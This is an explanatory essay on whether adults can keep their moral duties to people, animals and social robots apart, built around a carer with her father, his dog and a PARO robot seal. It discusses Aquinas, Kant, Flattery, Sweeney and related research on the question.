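# Whether People Can Keep Their Duties to Humans, Animals and Machines Apart

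## What it means to keep duties apart

Most people believe they have duties to other people, such as not hurting them and looking after a parent who can no longer manage alone. Many believe they have duties to animals as well. Fewer think people should behave decently toward certain machines, especially social robots, which engineers build to interact with people much as a person or an animal would. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether adults can hold all these duties at once without confusing them, so that cruelty, kindness or care meant for one kind of being does not change how they treat another. The view that adults can do this is called the separation view.

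A single household can contain all three cases. A woman looks after her elderly father, who has dementia. She also looks after his dog and a robot seal that he likes to hold in the afternoons. The seal is a PARO, a device that care homes use with dementia patients, and it doesn't need to be fed or walked. According to Noldus, in *Robots helping people with dementia*, its sensors react to touch, sound and movement, its flippers and eyes move, and its cry sounds like a baby harp seal's.

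The seal probably does the father some good. Wendy Moyle's team, in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), ran a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some had 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks, some had the same seal with its robotics disabled, and some had only usual care. On video, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, although a standard agitation questionnaire found no difference. The working seal's only advantage over the disabled one was that residents looked at it and talked more. So the daughter has a reason to keep the seal working for her father's sake.

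### Moral status and sentience

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. *Robots with Moral Status?* (DeGrazia 2022) divides the idea into three conditions: the being must have interests, moral agents must have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations must be based on its interests.

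DeGrazia argues that all sentient beings, and only sentient beings, have interests. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and DeGrazia also includes satisfaction and frustration. Something without this capacity cannot care what happens to it. A car needs oil to run, but it doesn't matter to the car whether it runs. The robot seal needs its battery charged in the same sense.

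On this account, the father and the dog both have moral status, and the father keeps his despite his dementia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most non-philosophers give the highest moral status even to severely impaired human beings, provided they are capable of consciousness, but no theory has yet justified this without giving the same status to most animals. The robot seal has no moral status, because nothing about its sensors and motors gives reason to think it feels anything. DeGrazia leaves open the possibility that some future robot might feel something.

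Not everyone ties moral status to sentience. Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* contrasts two views. On the common view, a being matters because of its own properties. On the relational view, held by the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, it matters because of its relationships with others and how they respond to one another. If Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are right, a robot seal that a family loves might have a moral claim of its own, and some of what looks like confusion below would not be a mistake. The common view is the working assumption in most of the debate.

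### Negative and positive duties

A negative duty is a duty not to do something to a being, such as hurt it, and a positive duty is a duty to do something for it, such as feed it. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) gave refraining from killing or robbing as examples of negative duties, and looking after children or aged parents as examples of positive ones. Foot argued that negative duties usually weigh more, so nobody may murder someone to bring food to their starving children. By the same reasoning, the daughter may not rob a neighbour to pay for her father's nurse. Positive duties can still be very strict. Foot observed that a man who lets his aged relatives starve may be as much a murderer as one who poisons them.

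The *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which covers England and Wales, contains both kinds of duty toward the dog. Notes on the Act from Defra, the environment ministry, group the main offences under "prevention of harm" and "promotion of welfare". The ban on causing unnecessary suffering applies to everyone and protects even strays. The welfare duty applies only to a person responsible for the animal, who must take reasonable steps to meet its needs, including a suitable diet and the chance to behave normally. Killing the dog humanely would not in itself breach the welfare duty, but killing her father would be murder however gently she did it. To keep her duties apart, she therefore has to remember what each one requires as well as which beings matter.

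Positive duties also compete for time and money in a way that negative duties rarely do. The daughter can refrain from hitting her father, the dog and the seal all at once, but she cannot feed her father while she is out with the dog. This is one reason why findings about cruelty, the subject of most of the debate, do not transfer easily to care.

### Duties to a being and duties regarding it

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, pointed out that people can have duties regarding rocks, buildings or lawns that are not duties *to* those things. A person owes a duty to a being for that being's own sake, while a duty regarding something concerns how to treat it but is owed to someone else. In Feinberg's example, custodians of the Taj Mahal may have a duty to preserve and maintain it, but they can hardly have a duty to help or benefit it, because a building has no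 good of its own. A trustee who looks after money left to a dog is in a different position, because the dog benefits.

The robot seal, like the Taj Mahal, is something a person can maintain but not benefit. The daughter's duty regarding the seal is indirect, which means that it rests on what she owes to others or to herself.

| | Negative duty | Positive duty | Whom she owes it to |
|---|---|---|---|
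| Father | Not to hit, rob or humiliate him | To feed him, visit him, call the doctor | Her father |
| Dog | Not to kick or poison it | To feed, house and exercise it | The dog, and also her father, who loves it |
| Robot seal | Not to smash it | To charge, clean and repair it | Her father, and the owner if someone lent it |

The row for the dog is the one philosophers have disputed. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, illustrates what he calls indirect duty views with a neighbour who kicks your dog. On such views the neighbour has wronged you, by upsetting you or damaging your property, but has not wronged the dog, just as someone who smashes your windshield has not wronged the car. Regan rejects this because the dog's pain matters in itself. Feinberg suggests finding out what somebody really believes by asking for whose sake they think they ought to treat the animal well.

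A close relationship adds duties without adding moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent, who has one reason not to kill a child because of what the child is and another because the child is theirs. A daughter likewise owes her father visits that she does not owe the man next door, but this does not mean she thinks her neighbor has a lower moral status.

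### Caring and its proper object

Whether a person reliably does her duty depends largely on her caring disposition, a settled tendency to notice a being's needs, feel for it and act on its behalf. Seidman (2016), in *The unity of caring and the rationality of emotion*, reduces caring to a disposition to attend to the object and to whatever bears on it, and a disposition to respond to the "real or apparent reasons" which those considerations provide. When the daughter hears her father cough at night, she attends by waking up, and her response includes both worrying and bringing him a glass of water.

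The phrase "real or apparent" covers the seal's cry, which gives her an apparent reason to comfort it. A person can attend to a thing and respond to such reasons for years, so on Seidman's account she can truly care about a machine. The machine may still not be a proper object of that care, meaning a being toward which such care is fitting. Sparrow (2002) argues in *The March of the Robot Dogs* that kindness and cruelty to animals are possible only because animals have needs. If a dog did not really suffer from hunger, it would not be cruel to leave it unfed, or kind to take trouble over its dinner.

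Whether something is a proper object of care depends on the kind of care. The father, unlike the dog, is a proper object of conversation about his will, but both are proper objects of comfort when frightened. The seal is a proper object of the care people give to a good tool or an heirloom, which is real and may be tender.

### Four ways in which duties could slide together

People who worry about confusion between duties often mean different things by it. They may have in mind any of at least four events, and each can happen in the household without the other three.

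Carry-over, which many studies call spillover, occurs when the way someone treats one kind of being changes how they treat another. Suppose the daughter gets used to silencing the seal by throwing it into a cupboard, and some months later this habit leads her to handle her father more roughly when he cries out. Gentleness could carry over too. None of this requires her to spend less time with her father, believe that the seal has feelings, or think less of him. To detect carry-over, an observer would have to see her conduct toward her father change after her conduct toward the seal did. Finding that people who handle seals roughly are also rough with people would not be enough, because a bad temper would produce both. The cleanest test is to assign people at random to treat a machine harshly or gently, then observe how they treat somebody else.

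Diversion occurs when one kind of being gets less time, money or feeling because someone spent it on another. In the personal essay *Down With Robots*, Simon imagines a relative who reasons that Grandma is happy with her robot dog and so does not need a visit. Sparrow had made a related complaint about policy, calling it perverse to answer the isolation of older people with robot pets instead of more human contact. The daughter who skips her Sunday visit may be as gentle as ever on Mondays and know that the robot seal is a machine. Detecting the diversion would require a record of her hours and some idea of how she would have spent them otherwise, since her father loses nothing if she cleans the seal when she would have been watching television.

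In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, a trial in a care home that also had a resident dog, residents talked to and touched the robot seal significantly more than the dog. To conclude that the robot took attention from the dog, we would also need evidence that the dog got less attention with the robot in the building than without it. The robot also drew more residents into conversation than the dog did, so a machine may add to human company as well as replace it.

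The daughter may also mistake a duty regarding the seal for a duty to it. She begins to feel that she owes it company, and apologises when she switches it off. Her care of the seal and her regard for her father may not change. To test whether she has made this mistake, we can imagine that her father has died and nobody else wants the seal. If she still thinks that she would wrong it by scrapping it, she has made the mistake. The dog is different, because she would wrong it by abandoning it even if no living person cared. Someone who thought that nothing was owed to the dog once its owner had died would be mistaking a duty to the dog for a duty regarding it.

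Finally, the daughter may think less of people because machines seem more like them. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill propose this effect in *AI induced dehumanization* (2025). When people see a machine as humanlike, they may judge machines and humans to be more alike. Since they still credit the machine with less of a mind than a person, the comparison lowers their view of people. The daughter might start to hear her father's repeated phrases as output, much like the seal's cry. She could do this without believing she owes the seal anything, and without neglecting or mishandling her father, at least for a while. Researchers could test for the effect by having some people meet a humanlike machine and others a plainly mechanical one, then asking both groups how much thought and feeling they see in other human beings. A seal is a weak case for this effect, and a care robot that talked would be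 a stronger one.

Time spent does not measure this loss of standing. The daughter may spend more time on the dog than on the man next door because the dog is hers, and still think the man's life matters far more.

### Knowing, feeling and acting

Suppose the seal falls off the bed and squeals while the father is asking for water. The daughter may flinch even though she knows the seal is not hurt. If she brings the water first, she has acted on the difference between her father and the seal without having felt it. Another carer might know exactly what the seal is and feel nothing for it, but still pick it up first because its noise is easier to stop than an old man's distress. This carer keeps the two apart in what she knows and feels, but not in what she does.

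A person can have one of these three abilities without having the others. Someone can quickly learn what a machine is by reading the manual, but their response to a cry may be much older and slower to change. Conduct depends on both belief and response, and also on things such as tiredness and convenience. Warm feeling does not guarantee fair conduct. Regan gives the example of a generous racist, whose real kindness toward members of his own race may still lead him to do wrong.

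Philosophers disagree about whether it is a fault to have feelings that go beyond one's beliefs. Sparrow argues that owners benefit greatly from robot pets only if they mistake them, consciously or unconsciously, for real animals, and that this mistake breaches a weak duty to oneself to see the world accurately. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno rejects the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental.

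The distinction also limits what a single study can settle. A study can test what adults know by asking whether a robot can feel pain, or what they feel by measuring their distress while someone hits it. Only how they treat people and animals shows whether they act on the difference, and that is the hardest of the three to measure.

There are four competing views of what happens in a household like this one. The first is that habits carry over. Kant thought that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward people, and several writers now say something similar about robots. The second, the separation view, is that adults can tell the cases apart and act accordingly. The third, which mainly concerns positive duties, is that care given to animals and machines reduces the care people receive. The fourth is that conduct toward a dog or a robot matters because of what it shows about a person's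 character. Someone could hold this view even if no human were ever treated worse as a result.

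## The view that cruelty and kindness carry over to people

The idea that cruelty and kindness carry over to people is much older than robots. Several of the people who made it famous did not believe that anyone owes anything to an animal. They wanted people to be gentle with animals because they feared that someone who was cruel to animals would become cruel to people.

### From Aquinas to Hogarth

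The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas came to the subject through laws in the Hebrew Bible that forbid people to boil a young goat in its mother's milk, muzzle an ox while it treads grain, or take a mother bird along with her young. St Paul had written that God does not care for oxen, so it was unclear why God would make such laws.

Aquinas's answer in the *Summa Theologiae* depends on a distinction between reason and passion. As far as reason is concerned, it does not matter how people treat animals, because God has put animals under human control. Pity, however, is a passion, and the suffering of either a man or an ox can provoke it. Someone who practises pity toward animals therefore becomes readier to pity other people, and Aquinas thought God had given the laws partly for this purpose. He turns to cruelty in *That Rational Creatures are governed by Providence for their own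 sakes*, a chapter of his *Summa Contra Gentiles*, where he argues that killing an animal is no sin, but that someone who practises cruelty on animals may go on to treat people cruelly.

The law about the goat is the closest of these cases to that of a robot, because it concerns an act that looks cruel but hurts nothing. Aquinas concedes that the dead goat cannot perceive how its flesh is cooked. He still finds something heartless in serving it with the milk that was meant to feed it, and he counts the law among those that teach pity.

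John Locke applied the argument to children in his 1693 book on education. Bear-baiting was popular in England at the time, and according to Education Week (2015), Locke wanted parents to stop their children from tormenting young birds and butterflies. He thought that children who got used to hurting animals would gradually become more callous toward people too.

William Hogarth's four engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751) follow Tom Nero, who tortures small animals, later beats a horse to death, and then murders his pregnant lover. In the last print, anatomists cut up his corpse after his execution. *Brutalisation Argument*, an entry by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, uses Nero's story to illustrate the argument that cruelty to animals can lead to cruelty to people. It adds that early animal protection laws rested on the same reasoning.

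Hogarth's prints show Tom Nero being cruel to animals before he is cruel to people, but they can't show that one caused the other. He may have been vicious from the start. Locke and Hogarth also both start with children, whose characters are still forming. Even if they were right about children, a man who starts kicking dogs as an adult might not change much.

### Kant's old dog

Most later writers start from Immanuel Kant. In his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as students' notes, Kant holds that animals are not self-conscious and exist only as means to human ends, so people have no direct duties to them. People do have indirect duties, because animal nature resembles human nature in some ways. Kant's best-known example is a man whose dog has served him long and faithfully. A human servant who had done the same would deserve a reward, so the man ought to keep the dog until it dies. Doing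 so helps him keep up the corresponding duties to people.

This is a positive duty, which is easy to miss because Kant's next example is a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer work. Kant says the man does not fail in a duty to the dog, since the dog "cannot judge", but the act is inhuman and damages the man's own humanity. He warns that anyone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

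Kant offers some evidence that cruelty and kindness to animals carry over to people. He cites Hogarth's prints, although he describes the second stage as a man driving his cart over a child and leaves out the horse. He reports that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because the sight of death has hardened them. His example of kindness is Leibniz, who examined a tiny worm and then carefully put it back on its leaf. Kant thinks tender feelings toward animals develop humane feelings toward people.

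These examples would not persuade a sceptic. The prints are fiction, and a rule about juries would show only what the English feared about butchers, not that they were right. Leibniz may have been kind to the worm because he was already kind.

Kant thought that cruelty to animals could sometimes be justified, despite the danger that it hardens people. He says that vivisectionists certainly act cruelly, but that their aim is praiseworthy and they can justify the cruelty because animals are instruments for human use. He does not think anyone can justify the same cruelty for sport.

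### Mistaking a duty regarding an animal for a duty to it

Kant returned to the subject in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in sections 16 and 17 of the part on virtue. According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), section 17 is the only text on animal ethics that Kant himself authorised.

In Section 16, Kant explains why people think they have duties to animals. He blames an "amphiboly", a confusion between two concepts that are easy to mistake for each other. He argues that when a man has a duty to someone, that other's will binds him, so the other must be a person, and one he can meet in experience. Animals, plants and minerals are not persons, and God and the angels cannot be met in experience, which leaves only human beings. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* quotes this passage to confirm that animals, for Kant, are things and not persons. On this view, a man who feels that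 he owes his horse something has mistaken a duty to himself, regarding the horse, for a duty to the horse.

In section 17 Kant argues that a man owes it to himself not to be cruel to animals, because cruelty dulls his sympathy with their pain and gradually weakens a natural disposition that helps him treat other people well. He may kill animals, and may work them within their strength, but he may not torture them in experiments that serve only speculation. His duty also includes gratitude to an old horse or dog, although strictly he owes it to himself. Kant goes further than Aquinas here, because a man who shoots his dog fails in a duty to himself however he later treats his neighbours.

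Kant thinks it is a mistake to believe that we owe duties to animals, but making that mistake is separate from becoming callous toward people through cruelty to animals. A man might believe that he owes his horse a comfortable old age and treat people no differently because of it. Another might agree with Kant that he owes his horse nothing, yet become callous toward people by beating it.

Kant's passages on lifeless things are of limited help with robots. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he objects to the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, such as crystals and plants, because it weakens people's capacity to love something apart from its use. That capacity prepares the way for morality, though it is not itself moral. In the *Lectures on Ethics* he says people should not destroy useful objects because somebody else may need them. The robot seal from the father's bedroom fits neither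 passage well, because it is manufactured rather than natural and it makes crying sounds, which ordinary useful objects do not.

Some Kantians reject Kant's conclusion about animals. Christine Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to deny that his ethics supports direct duties to animals. She points to an essay in which he imagines the first human telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for human use. In Kant's story, people discover that they must treat one another as ends at the same moment as they discover that they need not treat animals that way. Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, argues that Kantian ethics can even allow a positive duty, owed to animals themselves, to promote their welfare. If either is right, the man who feels that he owes his horse something is not confused. The claim about hardening would still stand, because beating a horse could make him worse to people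 whether or not it also wronged the horse.

Arthur Schopenhauer complained that Kant had reduced animals to something on which people practise their sympathy for one another. The complaint is strong because a dog's pain matters in itself, but it is much weaker when people practise on a machine that feels nothing. Kant's argument, which many readers now find inadequate for animals, may therefore suit robots better.

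### From animals to robots

In a 2009 article on artificially conscious robots, David Levy rejected the analogy with animal rights, arguing that animals can suffer and robots cannot. Flattery, who defends at length the extension of Kant's argument to robots, replies that this difference is irrelevant to the argument. Kant's reason for sparing a dog was that people who see its pain respond much as they do to human pain, and may lose that response if they treat the dog cruelly. He never gave the dog's suffering itself as the reason.

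Susan Anderson argued in 2011 that ethical rules must require respect even for things that lack moral standing, if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise treat one another worse. She added that the case is stronger the more a robot resembles a human being. Kate Darling argued in 2016 that if inhumane treatment of animals makes us inhumane, the same is true of our treatment of robotic companions. Her wording mixes this claim with another, that our actions toward non-humans "reflect our morality", even though an action can reflect a person's character without changing it.

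The worry also appears in policy documents. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a statement of ethical principles, has a clause against technology that encourages cruelty to robots that look and act like people or animals.

In a 2019 paper, Simon Coghlan and colleagues began from this clause. They summarised the paper that year in The Conversation, in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it, but it could make you a crueller person*. They found some reason to think that social robots could affect people's characters for better or worse, and they think this could happen even if people do not believe that robots have feelings. They ask readers to imagine a robot that cannot talk but struggles when someone attacks it, staggers, tries to get away and appeals to bystanders for help. Such a robot might provoke pity or cruelty in a way that a film character does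 not.

Coghlan and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion than Darling. They expect the largest effects in young children, and they think animals may be at greater risk than people because the law protects animals so little. This could be true even if years of kicking robots did not change how most adults treat people. Sparrow had denied that anyone can really be cruel to a thing without feelings, but Coghlan and colleagues leave the question open. They also suggest that laws against cruelty to robots may be excessive in a liberal society.

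### The argument in two premises

Flattery puts Kant's argument into a form that makes it easier to see what it needs. For animals, it goes roughly like this:

1. People who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to mistreat other people.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat others.
3. So people ought to avoid treating animals badly.

The version for robots replaces "animals" with "sentient-like robots", meaning robots that look and behave like beings that can feel. Treating something "badly" here means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

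Flattery assumes the second premise, treating it as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The first premise is a claim about cause and effect that only evidence can settle. Animals and robots need separate evidence, because cruelty to dogs might harden people even if cruelty to robot dogs did not. Flattery considers the research linking animal abuse to violence against people suggestive for robots too, but in 2023 knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans.

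Flattery's premise is about *regular* bad treatment, so it gives little reason to object if someone smashes a robot once. It also supports only a negative duty not to mistreat robots. Kant thought a master should feed his old dog for the rest of its life, but Flattery's version doesn't require anyone to look after a robot.

### How suppressing pity could harden someone

When the robot seal cries, the daughter who silences it by throwing it into a cupboard feels an urge to comfort it before she has thought about what it is. Flattery argues that moral reactions of this kind depend mainly on how a thing behaves, and much less on what the person believes about it. She overrides the urge and shuts the cupboard. Doing this once makes no difference, but after several hundred evenings the cry hardly moves her. She has no separate reaction for robot seals, so she has also weakened the urge that gets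 her out of bed when her father calls.

The first step has some support. Darling ran workshops in which groups of people spent about 45 minutes with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs, and then told each group to destroy its robot. Every participant refused, although they believed that the Pleos could not feel. But because they refused, they never suppressed their reluctance, and the workshops did not test whether following such instructions every day for a year would change how they treated their families.

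It is less clear what fades when somebody repeatedly suppresses a reaction. The daughter may lose some of her general response to distress. Or she may just learn to tell the seal's cry from her father's, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains but still hear the doorbell. Paula Sweeney makes a related objection that adults know robots feel no pain and so form different habits with them. Flattery answers that people react to robots despite what they know. This is true on the first evening, but it does not follow that by the three-hundredth the reaction will have faded towards people as well as seals.

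The last step is that a weaker reaction leads to worse conduct, and Kant himself gives a reason to doubt it. In the *Lectures on Ethics* he says that a man of cold temperament is reliable at all times, provided he has good principles and a good disposition. He even prefers this cold-blooded goodness to warm affection. A daughter who no longer feels much when her father calls may still get up because she knows she should. Flattery would answer that people cannot stop to deliberate about every encounter, so they mostly depend on quick reactions. If so, the damage would probably show first in things that nobody plans, such as the daughter's tone of voice or how long she waits for her father to finish a sentence, and she might never go as far as hitting him.

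### Whether kindness to machines would help too

Aquinas and Kant thought that both kindness and cruelty carry over to people. Kant also held that someone who begins by loving others out of obligation acquires a taste for it, and the love eventually becomes an inclination. Anderson similarly claims that people are more likely to respect one another if rules require them to treat other entities respectfully.

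But suppression explains only the harm from cruelty. If the daughter's reaction fades when she overrides it, then comforting the seal should keep the reaction from fading. For comforting the seal to make the reaction stronger than it was before she met the seal, moral feeling would also have to grow with exercise. Someone could consistently believe that kicking robots coarsens people and that petting them has no effect.

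Even if her feelings did grow stronger, a caring disposition also includes noticing what a being needs and acting on it. The seal gives her little practice at this because its signals are simple and never misleading, whereas her father may insist that he has eaten when he has not. She could answer the seal's cry every day for years without getting any better at telling what her father needs. The dog gives her more practice, because it has real needs that she can misjudge, and it loses weight if she forgets to feed it.

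Kant held in his lectures that we are kind-hearted only to the extent that we actually contribute to other people's happiness, and that wishes and tender feelings are not enough. By that standard, the daughter who strokes the seal alone in the kitchen practises very little kindness, because it makes nobody happier. If she strokes it beside her father because he likes to see it respond, she is being kind to him, and that is good whether or not kindness to the seal carries over to people.

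A robot might teach kindness because it was designed to. Flattery mentions Moxie, a robot designed to help children develop socially and emotionally, but says it is too early to judge the results. Even if Moxie worked, its lessons might be the reason, so we still wouldn't know whether being nice to a machine makes anyone nicer to people.

### Making fewer machines that seem to feel

Supporters of the argument usually want to protect robots. Flattery points out that a law protecting lifelike robots would protect the things that create the danger to people, and that manufacturers could avoid the danger by making fewer of them. Flattery therefore proposes a principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which designers would make robots seem as little like feeling beings as possible, other things being equal. This would remove more of the risk than a law would, and it would avoid a long dispute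 about robot rights.

The principle is more demanding than a well-known one from Margaret Boden and colleagues, who want a robot's machine nature to be transparent so that nobody can use the illusion of feeling to exploit vulnerable people. A clear panel that showed the circuits would meet their principle but not Flattery's, because a person who can see the circuits may still wince when the robot whimpers. Flattery's principle does allow some things that people choose to treat as companions. Some owners treat their robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and many people kept pet rocks in the 1970s, but neither object does much to provoke an involuntary reaction.

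Flattery allows exceptions where a lifelike robot does enough good, for instance in health care. The robot seal is an obvious candidate, although in the Australian trial the working seal helped residents only a little more than a switched-off one. That difference may matter a great deal to a lonely man, but it is a small benefit to weigh against the risk, if the risk is real.

The principle also looks less attractive if kindness carries over. Fewer lifelike robots would then mean fewer chances to practise kindness as well as cruelty, and the best policy would depend on how most people treat their robots. Flattery adds that no such choice exists for animals, which are not our products. This claim is slightly too strong, since people breed many dogs and cattle on purpose, but nobody can design a dog that does not seem to feel.

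### Whether the argument would ban too much

The second premise does not mention robots or animals. If people ought to avoid everything that makes them more likely to mistreat others, they should presumably not have a third drink or take a stressful job such as policing. Flattery considers this objection to basing law on the argument, and answers that only very lifelike robots are a serious concern, so the argument alone gives no reason to ban "pilsners and police officers". It adds that many other moral principles raise the same difficulty, because it is always hard to decide how much of morality to turn into law.

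The answer is fair, but it leaves out how large an effect must be to justify a ban. This omission is the biggest problem for Anderson's version, since almost everything people do has *some* chance of making them treat others worse. Kant avoids the problem by treating hardening as one drawback among several. He believed that butchers' work hardened them, but he did not propose closing their shops.

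On this more modest version, what people would give up matters as much as the risk. A town would lose a great deal by doing without police officers, but few people would miss the chance to beat a robot that begs them to stop, so even a small risk might be reason enough to refrain. It is a weaker reason for a law. Property law already forbids smashing a neighbour's robot, so a law based on the carry-over argument would add a ban on smashing one's own, which would have to apply inside people's homes.

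The case for a positive duty to look after robots is even weaker. Charging and repairing a robot takes time and money that its owner could spend on people, and there is no reason to think that letting its battery run down makes anyone callous. Ignoring a robot that cried as its power ran low might have that effect, but that would be a good reason to build the robot without the cry.

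## The view that adults can keep the duties apart

A person can feel for a robot and still know that it is a machine. Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* (2023) describes someone patting a small robot dinosaur, which closes its eyes as if content. When the dinosaur freezes, the person turns it over to check the batteries. Supporters of the separation view think that most adults can switch between these responses, and that neither one changes how they treat a dog or another person.

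The philosophers who have argued for this view were mostly replying to people who wanted rights for robots. They therefore write much more about duties not to harm than about duties to help, and ask whether hurting a robot would make anyone more likely to hurt a person.

### Why robots are not like animals

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued against the comparison between robots and animals that many robot ethicists had used. They accept that the two have some things in common. ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from Johnson's research group, mentions that people can train both and grow attached to both, and that both can help or harm people. But Johnson and Verdicchio think it matters more than any of these similarities that animals suffer and robots do not.

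They do not expect this to change. Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, quotes their view that future robots might have states that someone could equate with suffering, but that it is unclear what this could mean except as a metaphor. Danaher finds the argument weak because they give little reason for their claim that robots cannot suffer. Danaher's own view, ethical behaviourism, is that behaviour is the best evidence of another being's experiences because nobody can observe them directly. On this view, if a robot behaved as a sentient animal does, and nothing else in its behaviour pointed the other way, people ought to treat it as having moral status. Danaher does not claim that any existing robot meets this test.

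The dispute affects how hard it is to keep the duties apart. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, an adult can learn once that robots feel nothing and rely on that for life, whereas on Danaher's view she has to reconsider whether they feel anything whenever robots improve. Even if Danaher is right, the robot seal's cry would be poor evidence of pain, because its designers chose the sound for its effect on people.

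Johnson and Verdicchio also doubt that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. Farmers and slaughterhouse workers do violent things to animals as part of their jobs, and many of them are not violent to people. Kant had used butchers to argue the opposite. Neither observation settles much, because a slaughterhouse worker could become rougher with his family than he would otherwise have been without ever hitting anyone.

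The farmer is also a useful example because he knows his lambs can feel. If he can send them to slaughter and be gentle with his children, something other than a belief about sentience must be keeping his duties to each apart. He also has positive duties to the lambs, such as feeding them and treating their sore feet until they leave.

Johnson and Verdicchio think that lawmakers would not have to give robots rights even if cruelty to humanlike robots did make people crueller. Lawmakers could instead restrict what people do to robots, or restrict robots' design so that they show no signs of suffering, much as Flattery later proposed. Danaher doubts that designers could easily do this, because people tend to identify with anything that seems to act on its own, and acting on its own is part of what makes something a robot. Danaher also wants someone to test the suggestion that robots should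 regularly remind users that robots feel nothing. Such reminders from a crying robot seal would do little to comfort the father.

### A machine with a character laid over it

Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, proposes a way to understand people's feelings for robots without comparing robots to animals. In this model, a social robot is a mechanical object that wants nothing, combined with a "fictional overlay", a character whose wants and feelings people imagine. When a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under the sofa, its owner pities the character, who wants to get out.

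People already know two kinds of fictional character. A novelist supplies most of a character and the reader fills in a little, while a child playing with a teddy invents nearly everything. A robot falls between the two, because its designers supply the movements, the sounds and the feel of the fur, and the user makes up the rest. The father might decide that his seal dislikes loud television, although its designers gave it no such dislike.

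Sweeney thinks empathy distinguishes people's feelings for robots from their other attachments to objects. Someone may be sad when a wedding ring or a favourite bicycle gets damaged, but they do not feel sorry for the object. In *Social Robots*, Sweeney calls the attachment to robots life-enhancing and treats it as a natural continuation of people's relationship to fiction. Some writers want designers to avoid robots that encourage attachment, but Sweeney wants to keep the attachment and deny that it gives the robot any moral claim.

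One of Sweeney's examples is a robot that the US military tested for clearing landmines. It had several legs, lost one whenever it set off a mine, and crawled on with the rest. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he could not bear to watch, and called the test inhumane. Sweeney argues that the colonel might have felt the same about a wounded sniffer dog without having to put the robot and the dog in the same category.

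The example is a problem for the separation view because the colonel not only felt pity but also stopped the test of a machine that could have found mines before soldiers stepped on them. He presumably knew it was a machine, so this knowledge did not decide what he did, and soldiers might have been hurt as a result. One colonel tells us little about adults in general, and he may have had other reasons. But his case shows that knowing the difference between a robot and a dog is not enough to keep duties apart.

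Sweeney says people can "toggle" between the character's emotional pull and the knowledge that the robot is an object. She concedes that separating the two takes some effort once they are intertwined in the imagination. Flattery points out that her account makes claims about how people actually respond to robots, although she presents it as metaphysics and does not discuss the evidence it would need.

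Some of the separation view may therefore be advice about how to think of robots. Johnson and Verdicchio wrote that how people think about humanoid robots "is not predetermined", and they hoped that people would choose well. It may be good advice to think of the seal as a machine with a character laid over it, but tired people may not be able to follow that advice with a crying robot in the room.

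### Sweeney's arguments about cruelty

In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, Sweeney (2022) uses the model to argue against Kate Darling and David Levy's claim that harming robots would make people treat one another worse. All of these arguments concern negative duties.

The simplest objection is that correlation is not causation. Darling cites laws in many US states under which officials report animal abuse because it often occurs alongside child abuse. Sweeney replies that a general tendency to aggression could explain both. Flattery agrees that research has not established the direction of causation, but adds that even if a lack of empathy lies behind both kinds of abuse, continuing to abuse animals would probably make that lack worse. Sweeney has shown that the correlation does not prove that cruelty to animals carries over to people, but it may still do so.

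The most important argument about robots is that people believe a dog yelps because it is in pain, and they do not believe this about a robot. Someone who kicks a robot is therefore not getting used to causing what they believe is pain. Levy had also worried that children who saw their parents scream at a robot or hit it would conclude that they could treat people the same way. Sweeney compares this with a parent who hits a laptop when it crashes, which nobody expects to teach children to hit people. Children would draw that conclusion only if they saw robots as similar to human beings in some way. But the comparison fits poorly with the robots that worry Levy, which could beg the parent to stop. A child would see a much more humanlike scene than one with a laptop.

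Sweeney also compares robots with films. People leave the cinema in tears and a few minutes later laugh at how upset they were. Some characters stay with them longer, but people do not make life decisions out of empathy for someone who does not exist. Sweeney expects distress at seeing a damaged robot to fade in the same way, because viewers know the pain is not real.

A robot differs from a film in some ways. Sweeney herself notes that nobody gets hurt when a villain stabs James Bond, whereas someone who smashes a robot destroys a real object, and people often dislike watching destruction, even of a house they know is due for demolition. The seal will also be on the father's bed again tomorrow, whereas a film ends. More importantly, the film example shows how quickly a feeling passes, but people who believe in carry-over worry about what repeated *conduct* does to habits, and someone watching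 a film does nothing to the characters.

Sport is a better comparison in this respect, because boxers actually hit people. Sweeney points out that millions of people, including children, watch boxing on television, and that rugby players may tackle an opponent to the ground even if it injures him. If lawmakers banned violence to robots because it upset onlookers, they would have to explain why they allowed boxing. Sport also confines aggression to a setting with rules, among people who have agreed to take part. Sweeney suggests that sport may provide a safe release for aggression, and that attacking robots might conceivably do the same.

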